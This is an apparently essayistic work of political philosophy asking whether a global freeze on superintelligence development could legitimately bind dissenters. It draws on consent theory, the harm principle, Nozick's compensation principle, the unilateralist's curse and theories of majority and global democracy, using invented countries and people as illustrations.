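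Nobody has asked the world's people how they would decide on a freeze. The nearest thing to an agreed procedure is the United Nations Charter, which governments first signed in 1945, before most people now alive were born. Locke denies that a father can bind his son by any agreement. If he is right, it would be odd if a foreign minister could bind other people's grandchildren. Hume adds that human generations, unlike those of silkworms and butterflies, don't replace one another all at once. People are born and die every hour, so even a unanimous agreement would soon apply to people who had never made it.

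A referendum on the procedure would only raise the same problem again, since Mara could ask who had agreed to settle the procedure by referendum. The organizers also couldn't say that she accepted the outcome by voting no. If voting no counted as acceptance, she could preserve her objection only by not voting, and the people most opposed to the freeze would have the most reason to abstain.

### If consent is necessary

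Mara has not consented in any of these ways, so anyone who believes that political authority requires consent must conclude that a freeze would have no right to rule her. But if Simmons is right about how few people have consented to their own state, the same belief implies that Corra's parliament has no right to rule most Corrans either. Mara therefore can't reject the freeze for lack of consent and then claim that Corra's laws bind neighbors who never agreed to them. She would have to treat both as illegitimate or find a different objection to the freeze.

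Many philosophers don't think legitimacy requires consent. Rawls, for example, takes it to depend first on whether a state's coercive power is justified, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On that view, Mara's refusal doesn't settle whether the freeze is legitimate. Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but thought it so rare that "some other foundation of government must also be admitted".

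## May people be stopped from taking a risk that others would share?

That other foundation may be protection from danger. Police can take a drunk driver's keys without his permission because he endangers people who never agreed to the risk. Supporters of a freeze can similarly argue that superintelligence might kill people who had no part in building it, so its developers have no right to insist on going ahead. This argument works even if Mara consents to nothing. But it depends on how much risk people may impose on each other, and a freeze also harms people if it blocks a cure.

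### The harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that society may use force against people's will only to prevent harm to others, not to protect people from themselves. He applies this principle to risk as well as actual harm, so an act that poses a "definite risk of damage" to others falls outside personal liberty. Nobody could rightly stop Mara if she were risking only her own life, but she would be risking everyone else's too.

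Someone who wants to build superintelligence might object that she never consented to the freeze. But the same objection applies to building superintelligence, because the people who would share the risk haven't consented to it. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) gives the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still bear her share of the danger.

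Mill doesn't think a risk to others always justifies a ban. If people used poisons only for murder, he says, the state could ban making or selling them, but poisons also have innocent uses that a ban would prevent. He prefers warning labels and a register of buyers. The equivalent for AI would be to license large training runs and record who runs them. That may be enough for dangers that leave survivors to investigate. A register helps the police find a poisoner, but it would be useless after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

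For the harm principle to support a freeze, the freeze also has to reduce the danger, not just move or postpone it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programs. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance explosively once it ended.

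### The double veto

Suppose Ivo, a teacher in Aldova, is afraid of superintelligence and refuses to share the risk. Two rules might each seem fair to him and Mara. One is that nobody may expose other people to serious danger without their consent. The other is that nobody may forcibly stop other people's work without their consent. Together they lead to a deadlock:

1. Mara wants to build a superintelligence. Ivo objects to the danger, so she may not build it.
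2. Aldova wants to close her laboratory. Mara objects to the closure, so Aldova may not close it.
3. If neither gives way, either Mara continues or somebody stops her, and both outcomes break a rule.

Mara could end the deadlock by stopping voluntarily, or Ivo could by accepting the risk, but either way one person's veto would prevail over the other's.

Ivo's veto may take priority because stopping a wrongdoer doesn't wrong her, but this assumes that Mara is the wrongdoer. Mara could reply that she was working peacefully in her own building when Aldova threatened her with force. To decide between them, we need a baseline, meaning an account of what people may do and what they must put up with before anyone agrees to anything. Consent can't supply this baseline, because if everyone had to agree to it, Ivo and Mara could each veto the other's choice. Ivo would accept only a baseline that requires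 permission for dangerous projects, while Mara would accept only one that lets people work until somebody proves that they are doing harm.

Doing nothing isn't a neutral baseline either. Suppose Nela, a poor Bereskan, has a fatal lung disease that advanced AI might learn to cure. She could die because of the freeze, just as Ivo could die because of Mara's project. Ivo can point out that the disease would kill Nela, whereas Mara's machine would kill him. Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help, which favors Ivo. But the enforcers of a freeze would also be stopping somebody else from trying to help Nela.

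Letting everyone veto the risks that others impose on them would be unworkable. Every car journey slightly endangers pedestrians who haven't agreed to it, so one pedestrian's objection could close all the roads. A usable baseline has to permit some risks and forbid others.

### How much risk people may impose

The American philosopher Robert Nozick tries to find that baseline in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thinks individuals have rights that others may not violate even for the greater good, so he can't simply add up the benefits of a ban. He first asks why people shouldn't be free to injure one another as long as they pay full compensation. Even someone who thought $2,000 was a good price for a broken arm would spend the next month jumping at noises if a stranger said he might break their arm in that time and then pay them. Many people who were never attacked would be afraid too,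 and nobody would compensate them. Nozick therefore thinks a community may forbid acts that people fear even when they expect full compensation.

He adds that some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and that allowing people to inflict them only if they pay compensation would then amount to a ban. Human extinction is the clearest case, since no one would be left to pay or receive compensation.

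Mara's project might not hurt anyone, however, and Nozick admits that he has no principled way to say how small a risk must be before people may impose it. He considers multiplying the probability of a harm by its size and forbidding anything above some limit. But if the limit is the smallest harm that violates someone's rights, and stealing a penny violates them, almost any chance of killing someone would be over the limit.

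Superintelligence adds a further difficulty because everyone would face the same risk at once. For each person, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people is about as dangerous as traveling a few hundred miles by car, but the expected number of deaths is 8,000. A limit on each person's risk might allow the project, while a limit on total expected deaths would surely forbid it. People worried about superintelligence often put the chance at 1 percent or more. At 1 percent, expected deaths would be 80 million, and either limit could justify a ban.

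Risks that are tolerable separately can also be intolerable together. Nozick notes that forbidding them all would be needlessly strict, but that without a government nobody is entitled to choose which to allow. Twenty laboratories in different countries would be in much the same situation.

He also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would agree to impose normal risks of death on each other, since each would gain the same freedom. This explains well why we let each other drive, but it doesn't cover superintelligence, because Ivo and the girl in Azerbaijan are not doing anything comparable to what Mara is doing.

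Somebody must still decide how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk is acceptable. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that a tiny minority should not have privileged influence over the fate of humanity. It criticizes scholars of human extinction, who cluster in a few elite universities and rely heavily on very rich donors. Its argument counts against letting those scholars decide by themselves to impose a freeze, but it counts equally against letting Mara decide that the risk is worth taking.

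### What enforcers would owe dissenters

A ban on a risky act can be justified and still require compensation. Under Nozick's Principle of Compensation, people who make themselves safer by forbidding acts that only might harm others must compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. His example is a driver with epilepsy, who might have driven all his life without an accident. If others forbid him to drive, they should make up for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. Nozick argues that they may have the right to forbid his driving only on condition that they compensate him. He therefore rejects the view that they either have the right and owe him nothing, or lack it and should leave him alone.

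The philosopher Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, identifies three cases in which Nozick would require different payments. Applied to a freeze, they look like this:

| Situation | Example | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone threatens a risky act only to sell a promise not to do it | Beresk starts a superintelligence program so that other countries will pay it to stop | None |
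| Someone has their own reasons for the act, but others would be better off without it | Mara wants to build a superintelligence | Enough to remove any disadvantage |
| Others benefit from being able to trade with someone | Inspectors take over a firm's computers for safety tests | The price the firm could have negotiated |

Mara's payment depends on what counts as a disadvantage, which Nozick never defines. Handfield infers that disadvantage can't depend on personal tastes, because Nozick would let a state forbid private punishment if it offered people its own protection, and someone who loved the thrill of revenge would get nothing extra for losing it. So Mara would get nothing for losing the excitement of discovery. She wouldn't get her expected profits either, since Nozick thinks a manufacturer who has to give up a dangerous process is not disadvantaged if other profitable work remains.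 A 60-year-old engineer whose only skill had become illegal would have a better claim to compensation.

The people who gain security should pay, and here that is nearly everyone. Countries could reasonably raise the money through a fund to which each contributes according to its wealth. Nozick thinks that if a ban is worth less to its supporters than it costs the people they restrict, the supporters won't be able or willing to pay enough compensation, and the ban rightly won't happen. But ability to pay is a poor test of a ban's worth when supporters are much poorer than the developers. A subsistence farmer could value her life as highly as Mara values her laboratory and still be unable to pay Mara enough to give it up.

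Nela's position is worse. The freeze forbids her only to use a treatment that doesn't exist, and nobody else has it either. Read literally, the principle doesn't count her as disadvantaged, so she gets nothing, although she may die. This seems to be a gap in the principle. Money wouldn't close it, because some benefits are irreplaceable, and for Nela a cure has no substitute. Handfield contrasts a banknote, which any other note of the same value can replace, with freedom of movement, which has few substitutes.

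Enforcers could still make Nela's loss less likely. They could exempt medical AI that doesn't pose a comparable danger, pay for ordinary research on the diseases that AI developers hoped to cure, and supply any resulting treatments at low prices in countries like Beresk. They would owe patients at least these measures. But if only superintelligence could have cured Nela in time, nothing they could give her would be adequate.

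Without a freeze, developers would also owe something to the people they put at risk. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers consider arranging compensation for people exposed to a danger even if the harm never happens. This matters most when the harm would kill the victims or the culprit couldn't pay. For superintelligence, they want everyone who shares the risk to share the benefits if it goes well. That would make Mara's project fairer, but Ivo might still prefer not to have his life risked on it, whatever his share.

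The philosopher Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's defense of the state fails at every step, partly because Nozick implicitly treats rights as less than absolute. If Mara's rights were absolute, compensating her wouldn't entitle Aldova to override them. But Ivo could claim an absolute right not to face her danger, which would bring back the deadlock. To avoid it, Mara would have to say that risk alone never violates anyone's rights, and then Ivo could complain only after the catastrophe.

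### The unilateralist's curse

Letting each developer decide for itself would be a problem even if they all wanted only to benefit humanity. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that it would be a mistake. The other thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, which cools the planet for everyone. When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic party decides for everybody, and it may be the most optimistic because it has made the largest error in judging the benefits and harms.

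Suppose 20 laboratories could build a system that is in fact harmful, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64 percent. If only one laboratory could build it, the chance would be 5 percent.

Vetoes create the reverse problem, because one party's mistake can block a good project. If 20 parties must all approve such a project and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, at least one will block it about 64 percent of the time. This applies to superintelligence, if it would be safe, and also to a good freeze. A freeze that needs all 20 capable states to join will fail just as often if each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing.

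These figures assume that the parties' mistakes are independent. If all 20 laboratories relied on the same safety test, they would all be wrong whenever the test was wrong, and the chance of a mistaken launch would be 5 percent however many laboratories there were. Real laboratories read the same research and hire each other's staff, so with a 5 percent error rate the true figure would probably be between 5 and 64 percent. Shared mistakes also make agreement less reassuring, because 20 approvals based on one test provide no more evidence of safety than one approval does.

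The two errors can also differ in how much harm they do and how long they last, since parties can reconsider a veto but cannot undo a launch that kills everyone. Suppose the 20 parties decide again each year, and their mistakes are independent across parties and years. After three years, there is a 74 percent chance that they will all have approved the good project in at least one year. If any of them could act alone, there is a 95 percent chance that somebody will have launched the harmful one. This is a reason to prefer vetoes when a mistaken launch would be irreversible, though it is weaker if a mistaken veto could also become permanent.

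Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people should become less willing to act alone or block others alone. For example, they could ask whether they would still go ahead if they assumed they were the most optimistic member of the group. Majority voting is another proposed remedy, but it needs a separate argument for why the losers should accept the result. Scientists have sometimes solved the problem voluntarily. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They met at the Asilomar conference in February 1975 and broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing. The pause was short and the scientists agreed to it, so it is limited evidence for a long freeze imposed on people who refuse.

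Unilateral action has a respectable history too. Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against doing so. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, defends this kind of independence. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm, but suggest that its successes may be easier to remember than its failures. One failure they cite is that of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Whatever the overall record, these decisions are a poor guide to one that the world might not survive, because it survived all of them.

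Some critics object that the curse doesn't affect everyone who can act alone, because people who understand it can correct for it by being more cautious. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, makes this argument. They are right, but a freeze is meant for developers who don't make this correction, or who make it and still go ahead. The curse gives these developers a reason to distrust their own judgment, but it doesn't show who has the right to stop them.

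### Freedom of research and the right to science

Mara has a legal argument for her freedom as well as a moral one. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, recognizes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. It also commits states to respect the freedom necessary for scientific research. Mara would rely on that commitment, while the right to benefit is more useful to Nela.

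Neither right is absolute, but under Article 4 of the covenant, a state may limit them only by law, only in ways compatible with the nature of the rights, and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. The UN committee that monitors the covenant applied this to science in its General Comment 25 of 2020, which is influential but not binding. The committee says limits must be proportionate, so a state should choose the least restrictive measure that would work, and the measure's burdens shouldn't outweigh its benefits. States have an especially strict duty to justify restrictions on the content of research. The committee also supports precaution when science might cause serious and irreversible harm, even without full certainty, but warns that precaution should not obstruct beneficial progress.

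A published law that limited the largest training runs for five years could plausibly meet this test, but a ban on all AI research probably could not, since it would stop much harmless work. According to Bostrom, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban that also covers research into better AI algorithms. Under such a ban, scientists could break the law by working out and publishing certain mathematics. That might be justified if a published algorithm would let anyone build a dangerous system on a home computer, but a state should have to show that limiting the hardware wouldn't be enough.

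The covenant helps dissenters less in some countries than in others. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn note that the United States has not ratified it, so an American laboratory couldn't invoke it against its own government. Beresk's dictator could pass a law against AI research, but he would struggle to show that it served the welfare of a democratic society.

### The claims of the ill and the poor

Bostrom makes the case for people like Nela in his 2026 paper. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

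His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch goes well, that average rises to 1,400 years, because everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching therefore increases average life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster is below about 97 percent, since a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, more than the 40 they would otherwise have. The limit is this high largely because the assumed benefit is so large. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33 percent.

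In another model, people can wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. They should wait as long as another year of safety work would save more expected years of life than the delay would lose. Bostrom's formula implies that they should launch once the chance of disaster has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where m₀ is today's yearly death rate of 1/40, m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. If the danger falls by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19 percent. Starting from a 50 percent risk, people would wait about nine years and then launch with a 19 percent chance of extinction.

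Bostrom doesn't claim that these models settle what governments should do. They count only people alive now, although extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. He thinks a brief pause could be valuable once researchers have a system capable of superintelligence and can test it directly. But if his assumptions are roughly right, a freeze of several decades would leave most living people worse off.

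The surgery comparison leaves out what matters most to dissenters, which is that a surgeon needs the patient's consent and doesn't put anyone else in the hospital at risk by operating. Superintelligence would put 8 billion people at risk, including many who had refused it. A higher average life expectancy doesn't entitle anyone to overrule them. Haggstrom might be among those refusing. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent", and at 58 he worries that AI could kill him before he turns 65.

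People's interests also differ. Suppose success would give everyone 20 more years. Nela, who has one year left, would gain on average from any gamble with less than about a 95 percent chance of disaster. A healthy 20-year-old with 60 years left would gain on average only if the chance were below 25 percent. At a risk between those two figures, it would be rational for Nela to favor a launch and for the 20-year-old to refuse it.

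We let rescuers endanger bystanders a little. An ambulance driver may go faster than other traffic, but may not drive through a crowd to save a patient. Nela's illness could similarly justify a small risk to others, and it gives her a strong claim to any medical research that is safe. But it doesn't give her, or Mara on her behalf, a right to take a substantial risk with everyone's lives.

Bostrom adds that poor people tend to die sooner and have less to lose, so a policy that prioritized the worst off would favor an earlier launch. That depends on whether poor people would get the benefits. Many people already die of diseases that existing medicines can treat. If a cure produced by superintelligence reached Aldova years before Beresk, Nela might die waiting for it, even though she had taken the same risk as the Aldovans. Bostrom mentions that the leading country's citizens might benefit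 more than others, but leaves such questions out of his analysis.

He also warns that the people who control a pause may always be healthy enough to wait and may keep extending it. Even a five-year freeze with a vote on renewal has this problem, because some of the people who most wanted it to end will have died before the vote. Patients should therefore have a say from the start in what the freeze exempts, and officials should be able to approve a safe treatment before the renewal vote.

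## Could a majority of the world bind the rest?

Any vote to start or renew a freeze would have losers. In a democracy the losers normally have to accept the result, even if they never consented to anything, so perhaps Mara would have to accept a freeze that most of the world voted for. That depends on why majorities may bind minorities, and on whether those reasons also apply to a worldwide vote.

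### Why majorities may bind minorities

One reason is that majority rule treats voters and options equally. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions, which the textbook chapter *Voting* lists:

1. Anonymity: it doesn't matter who casts which vote.
2. Neutrality: neither option has a built-in advantage.
3. Decisiveness: there is always a result, though it may be a tie.
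4. Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and another voter switches to it, it wins.

A two-thirds rule breaks neutrality, because the proposal needs far more votes to win than the status quo does. Giving each state one vote breaks anonymity between people, because Tuvalu's vote would represent about 10,000 people and India's nearly 1.5 billion.

May's theorem covers only two options, and a vote on a freeze would probably have more. Suppose the voters divide equally into three groups:

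| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | Permanent ban | Five-year moratorium | No freeze |
| Moderate | Five-year moratorium | No freeze | Permanent ban |
| Developers | No freeze | Permanent ban | Five-year moratorium |

The developers put the moratorium last because they would rather sell their laboratories than pay to keep them idle. Two-thirds of voters prefer the ban to the moratorium, two-thirds prefer the moratorium to no freeze, and two-thirds prefer no freeze to the ban. So whichever option wins, a majority prefers another option to it. If the chair first puts the ban against the moratorium, the ban wins and then loses to no freeze. If the chair starts with the moratorium against no freeze, the moratorium wins and then loses to the ban.

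The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* reports that scholars disagree about how common these cycles are. It also points out that a process can be fair even if its result is indeterminate, as with a coin toss. But if a ban won only because of the order in which the options were put to a vote, nobody could truthfully tell Mara that the world had chosen it.

Another argument is that majority rule overrules the fewest people. A theorem named after the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor holds that majority rule gives each voter the best chance of getting their way if everyone is equally likely to favor either of two options. With three voters who decide independently, you get your way under majority rule unless both of the others disagree with you, so your chance is 75 percent. If any change needed all three votes, you could always block a change you disliked, but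 you would get one you wanted only a quarter of the time, so your overall chance would be 62.5 percent.

This argument assumes that people don't know how often they will be in the minority, that they have no special attachment to the status quo, and that losing is about equally bad for everyone. The last assumption is doubtful for a freeze, because Aldovans who mildly prefer one might outvote Nela, whose life may depend on the result. Mara also knows which side she will be on. People who lose one vote on taxes or roads can expect to win others, but a permanent freeze might be decided by a single vote, with no later ones to make up for the loss.

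Majorities may also be more likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits this argument to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. If voters are each more likely than not to identify the correct option, vote for what they believe, and judge independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 99.97 percent, but that would take nearly 30,000 voters.)

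But if each voter were right only 49 percent of the time, the same majority would be right about 2 percent of the time. Nobody knows which side of 50 percent the public is on when judging whether a machine that doesn't yet exist would kill everyone. Voters' judgments probably wouldn't be independent either, because billions of people would rely on the same few experts and news reports. And governments don't always vote sincerely. Beresk's dictator backed the freeze to get a loan, so his vote isn't evidence about superintelligence.

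The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. How likely a disaster is may have one, but how much risk to accept for the sake of Nela's cure is partly a question of values. Even on factual questions, Condorcet's reasoning can favor giving experts' votes more weight. When voters are known to differ in reliability, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Social Choice Theory* gives the best weight for each vote as proportional to log(p/(1−p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time should have over five times the weight of someone who is right 60 percent of the time. Kaplan and Miotti would probably disagree about which voters are more reliable.

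If all of Condorcet's assumptions held, the majority would almost certainly be right, and Mara would have a strong reason to change her mind. But people can accept an election result and still think the winners are wrong, and a good account of majority rule should explain why they ought to accept it anyway.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano's explanation is based on equality. People disagree about how to run the world they share, and they are biased and often mistaken about each other's interests. An equal vote treats them as equals in a way that everyone can see. If Mara evades a law made this way, she acts as though her judgment should count for more than everyone else's. The philosopher Peter Singer describes democracy as a compromise between people who would each like to be dictator. This compromise could end the deadlock between Ivo and Mara, since each would give up their veto in return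 for a vote.

Of these arguments, Christiano's comes closest to showing that a dissenter would owe obedience to a worldwide majority, but it has built-in limits. If a majority's authority comes from equal standing, the majority loses that authority when it takes away some people's democratic or civil rights. The argument also works only if the votes are equal, which depends on how they are counted.

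### Which majority?

A large majority of states can contain a small minority of people, because many of the UN's 193 members are very small. The 129 least populous members, two-thirds of the total, have about 720 million inhabitants, or roughly 9 percent of the 8.2 billion people the UN estimates were alive in 2025. With one vote each, they could pass a freeze by a two-thirds majority over the objections of governments that rule the other 91 percent. A simple majority requires only 97 states, and the 97 least populous have about 3.5 percent of the world's people.

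If votes were weighted by population, power would shift to the most populous states. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil hold just over half of humanity. Those seven could pass a freeze over the objections of the other 186, but they would have less than 4 percent of the vote if each state had one vote.

The treaty between Aldova and Beresk shows that the method of counting can matter even when nobody changes their mind:

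| Method | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per government | 2 | 1 | Passes |
| Governments weighted by population | 90 million | 10 million | Passes |
| One vote per person | 46 million | 54 million | Fails |
| One vote per country, decided by referendum | 2 | 1 | Passes |

The first and last methods produce the same vote count, but a different country loses. Corra is outvoted when governments decide, but when the people of each country decide, Corra votes for the freeze and Beresk is outvoted. Weighting governments by population doesn't help the Bereskans either, since their dictator would cast 30 million votes for a freeze that 24 million of them oppose.

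A supporter of the treaty might suggest leaving the Bereskans out of the per-person vote, because nobody can vote freely in a dictatorship. The freeze would then win, with 40 million of the remaining 70 million people in favor, so whoever decides who votes can decide the result.

Philosophers call the question of who should get a vote the boundary problem. A vote can't settle it, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* describes two common answers, which are to include everyone subject to a decision or everyone it significantly affects. These answers often conflict. For example, people in a country outside the World Trade Organization aren't subject to its rules, but the tariffs it regulates still affect them.

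A worldwide freeze is unusual because both answers include nearly everyone, since the freeze would apply to everybody and many of its effects would too. That doesn't quite solve the problem. Corrans would be subject to the freeze only if others imposed it on them, so their being subject to it can't give those others the right to impose it. It does give Corrans a good claim to a vote if one is held. The people affected by a decision about superintelligence also include children and people not yet born, who can't vote.

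The affected-interests answer is also a problem for Mara. If everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it, then Ivo and the girl in Azerbaijan should have a say in whether she builds a superintelligence. She can't consistently use the principle to demand a vote on the freeze and then launch without one. She might reply that having a say can mean negotiating instead of voting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the phrase as unclear, but she hasn't negotiated with them either.

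### A parliament for the world

Some philosophers would give the world's people a direct vote on questions like this. David Held and Daniele Archibugi are the best-known advocates of cosmopolitan democracy, in which a global parliament and international courts would deal with problems that states can't solve alone, such as climate change and the spread of nuclear weapons. States would keep most of their powers. Advocates argue that people should be able to shape the conditions of their own lives, and that other countries or international bodies now decide many of those conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only about half of states are democracies, so a system that relies on governments to speak for their people leaves much of the world unrepresented.

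A global parliament would be a better source of authority for a freeze than a conference of diplomats, because Bereskans would at least have their own representatives. But this advantage depends on free elections, which their dictator has no reason to allow. Critics also doubt that states would ever give up the necessary powers, and some object that the model spreads Western institutions to the rest of the world.

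*Global Democracy* (Oxford University Press, 2019), a case study for students, raises objections that would apply even if states were willing. It imagines an assembly with one member for every million people. With today's population, about 2,900 of its roughly 8,200 members would represent India and China. The case study argues that equal votes are fair only if people have roughly equal stakes in the whole range of decisions. Fellow citizens usually do, since the same state affects nearly everything in their lives, but the world's people don't. Trade, for instance, is 10 to 15 percent of some economies and 60 to 70 percent of others, so an equal vote on trade rules would let people with little at stake overrule people with a great deal at stake.

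Another problem raised in the case study is persistent minorities, groups that keep losing votes and have no real prospect of winning. The world's regions have different problems and cultures, and some might never be part of a winning coalition. Under Christiano's theory, this undermines the majority's authority over the minority, even if the majority means well, because strangers with different biases always decide what is good for the minority. If Aldovans and Bereskans voted as blocs, Corra's 10 million people could lose every vote for a century.

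This isn't certain to happen. According to the case study, larger electorates sometimes have fewer persistent minorities, because groups outnumbered at home can find allies abroad. Corra's AI developers might ally with Bereskan patients. Democracies can also protect minorities by, for example, leaving some decisions to regions or requiring the main groups to agree. A freeze can't use either protection, because a region that decided for itself could build a superintelligence, and requiring the groups to agree would give each of them the hold-out's veto.

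Another worry is that no worldwide political parties, unions or news media exist to inform voters and watch officials. Without them, the case study argues, elites would rule with few checks. Such weak oversight would be a particular concern for an international inspectorate that could enter any laboratory.

Christiano therefore thinks international rules should come mainly from agreements between representative states. In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015), he objects both to giving each state one vote, since states differ so much in size, and to pooling citizens' votes across borders. If China and Vietnam made treaties by a pooled vote, the Chinese would outnumber the Vietnamese by about 14 to 1. Each person would have equal power, but outsiders could keep rewriting Vietnam's laws in ways that didn't fit the rest of its legal system. Christiano thinks this would damage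 the institutions that do most to protect people and hold those in power accountable.

He adds that when nobody knows how to solve a global problem, states should be free to try different approaches. That seems sensible for reducing poverty, because a country that tries a bad policy mostly harms itself and others can learn from it. It is much less persuasive for superintelligence, where one country's failed experiment could kill everyone. (Even on his view states can't refuse to cooperate for just any reason, and his test for when they may is a separate matter.)

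### Are the stakes equal after all?

The objection about unequal stakes may not apply to a freeze. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, rejects global democracy, as Christiano does, but for a different reason. If countries can avoid threatening each other's fundamental interests by limiting their dealings, they can treat each other justly without common rules, so they may choose whether to have them. On this view, outvoting Vietnam on trade is wrong because Vietnam has no duty to join the scheme.

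Sometimes, though, countries can't avoid each other. Lefkowitz thinks climate policy may be one of the few matters in which everyone on Earth has a significant and roughly equal stake. The philosopher Laura Valentini had argued that Bangladeshis have more at stake than the British because climate change threatens them more. Lefkowitz replies that this is true only in the short term, and that although Bangladeshis may want a lower limit on warming, both peoples have an equal interest in where the limit is set.

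A superintelligence that could kill everyone would fit this description even better than climate change, because no country could avoid the danger by keeping to itself. If he is right, the stakes would be close enough to equal for a worldwide vote on superintelligence to be fair, even if one on tariffs would not be.

It is less clear that the benefits are equally important to everyone. Nela has much less to lose from a launch than a healthy 20-year-old does. Lefkowitz could reply that they have an equal interest in whether to launch and merely prefer different answers, but this seems too easy, because it would make almost any conflict of interests disappear. The argument is strongest for a narrow ban on systems that could plausibly cause extinction. Christiano's objection still has force against a freeze on all frontier AI, which would close some people's businesses and hardly affect others.

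Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, argues that states have very different stakes and that power should be proportionate to them. This would be hard to apply to a freeze. Mara could claim extra votes because she would lose her laboratory, Nela because she might lose her only chance of a cure, and Ivo because he does not want to die for either of them. Someone would have to compare these claims before the vote, and that comparison would settle much of what the vote was supposed to decide.

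Christiano hopes for much more centralized democratic institutions in the long run, but he thinks attempting a global federal state "even in the next couple hundred years" would be self-defeating, mainly because running one justly would take more information than anyone can handle. People who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long. They would have to rely on institutions that already exist or that they could set up quickly, and these fall well short of a fair world parliament.

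### Living under someone else's majority

Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, starts from a different value, freedom from domination. People are dominated when a power they can't check can interfere with them at will, even if it never does, so a kindly colonial governor still dominates his subjects. Pettit argues that majority rule isn't enough to prevent domination, because a state that follows only the majority is an alien power to any fixed minority. In his view, everyone who accepts that they are no more special than anyone else should share in setting the terms on which the state acts.

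He proposes a "tough-luck test". Suppose the government decides to build a prison near your house. If you can see the decision as bad luck under rules that you helped to control, the state isn't dominating you. If you have reason to see it as the work of a hostile or indifferent will, it probably is. An Aldovan who lost the referendum might pass this test, at least if the campaign was fair and the courts would hear her complaints, but a Bereskan would not. Corrans would have no reason to see a freeze as bad luck if Aldova wrote the rules and exempted its own laboratories.

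Pettit applies the same reasoning to countries. He assumes that states will continue to exist, since a state that gave up its power would only let another take over its territory. He therefore wants a world of free peoples, each in control of its own state and not under the power of another state, a corporation or an international agency. A world majority that could overrule Corra whenever it liked would also have this kind of power over it.

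But Pettit says a people's freedom doesn't include "one-sidedly contributing to global bads" such as harmful climate change or antibiotic-resistant bacteria, just as your freedom doesn't include a right to injure your neighbors. Building a dangerous superintelligence would surely count as well. Corra could therefore object to domination by the rest of the world but could not claim a right to endanger it.

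This is a better position for supporters of a freeze than simple majority rule, because it doesn't depend on Corra being outnumbered. It would apply equally to India, if India had the dangerous laboratory. But it doesn't provide a way to decide whether a particular project is dangerous. Pettit expects the limits of national freedom to emerge "over the long haul of debate and compromise", and a government that fears superintelligence might not want to wait for that.

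### How large a majority?

Many people would feel better about a freeze if 80 percent of the world supported it instead of 51 percent. In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask what voting rule self-interested people would choose before they knew which future votes they would win. A higher threshold makes it less likely that others will pass decisions that harm you, and under unanimity you can block any such decision. But it also makes decisions slower and harder to reach, because each remaining opponent can hold out for concessions. The best rule minimizes the total of the expected harm and the effort of reaching decisions.

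Suppose 100 equal countries are choosing a rule for global restrictions on technology. In the table, which uses invented figures, the total in the fourth column is lowest at 67 votes. However, a simple calculation like this leaves out the harm that a laboratory might do while the countries fail to agree. The last two columns add it:

| Votes needed | Cost of being overruled | Cost of deciding | Total | Cost of unchecked danger | New total |
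|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
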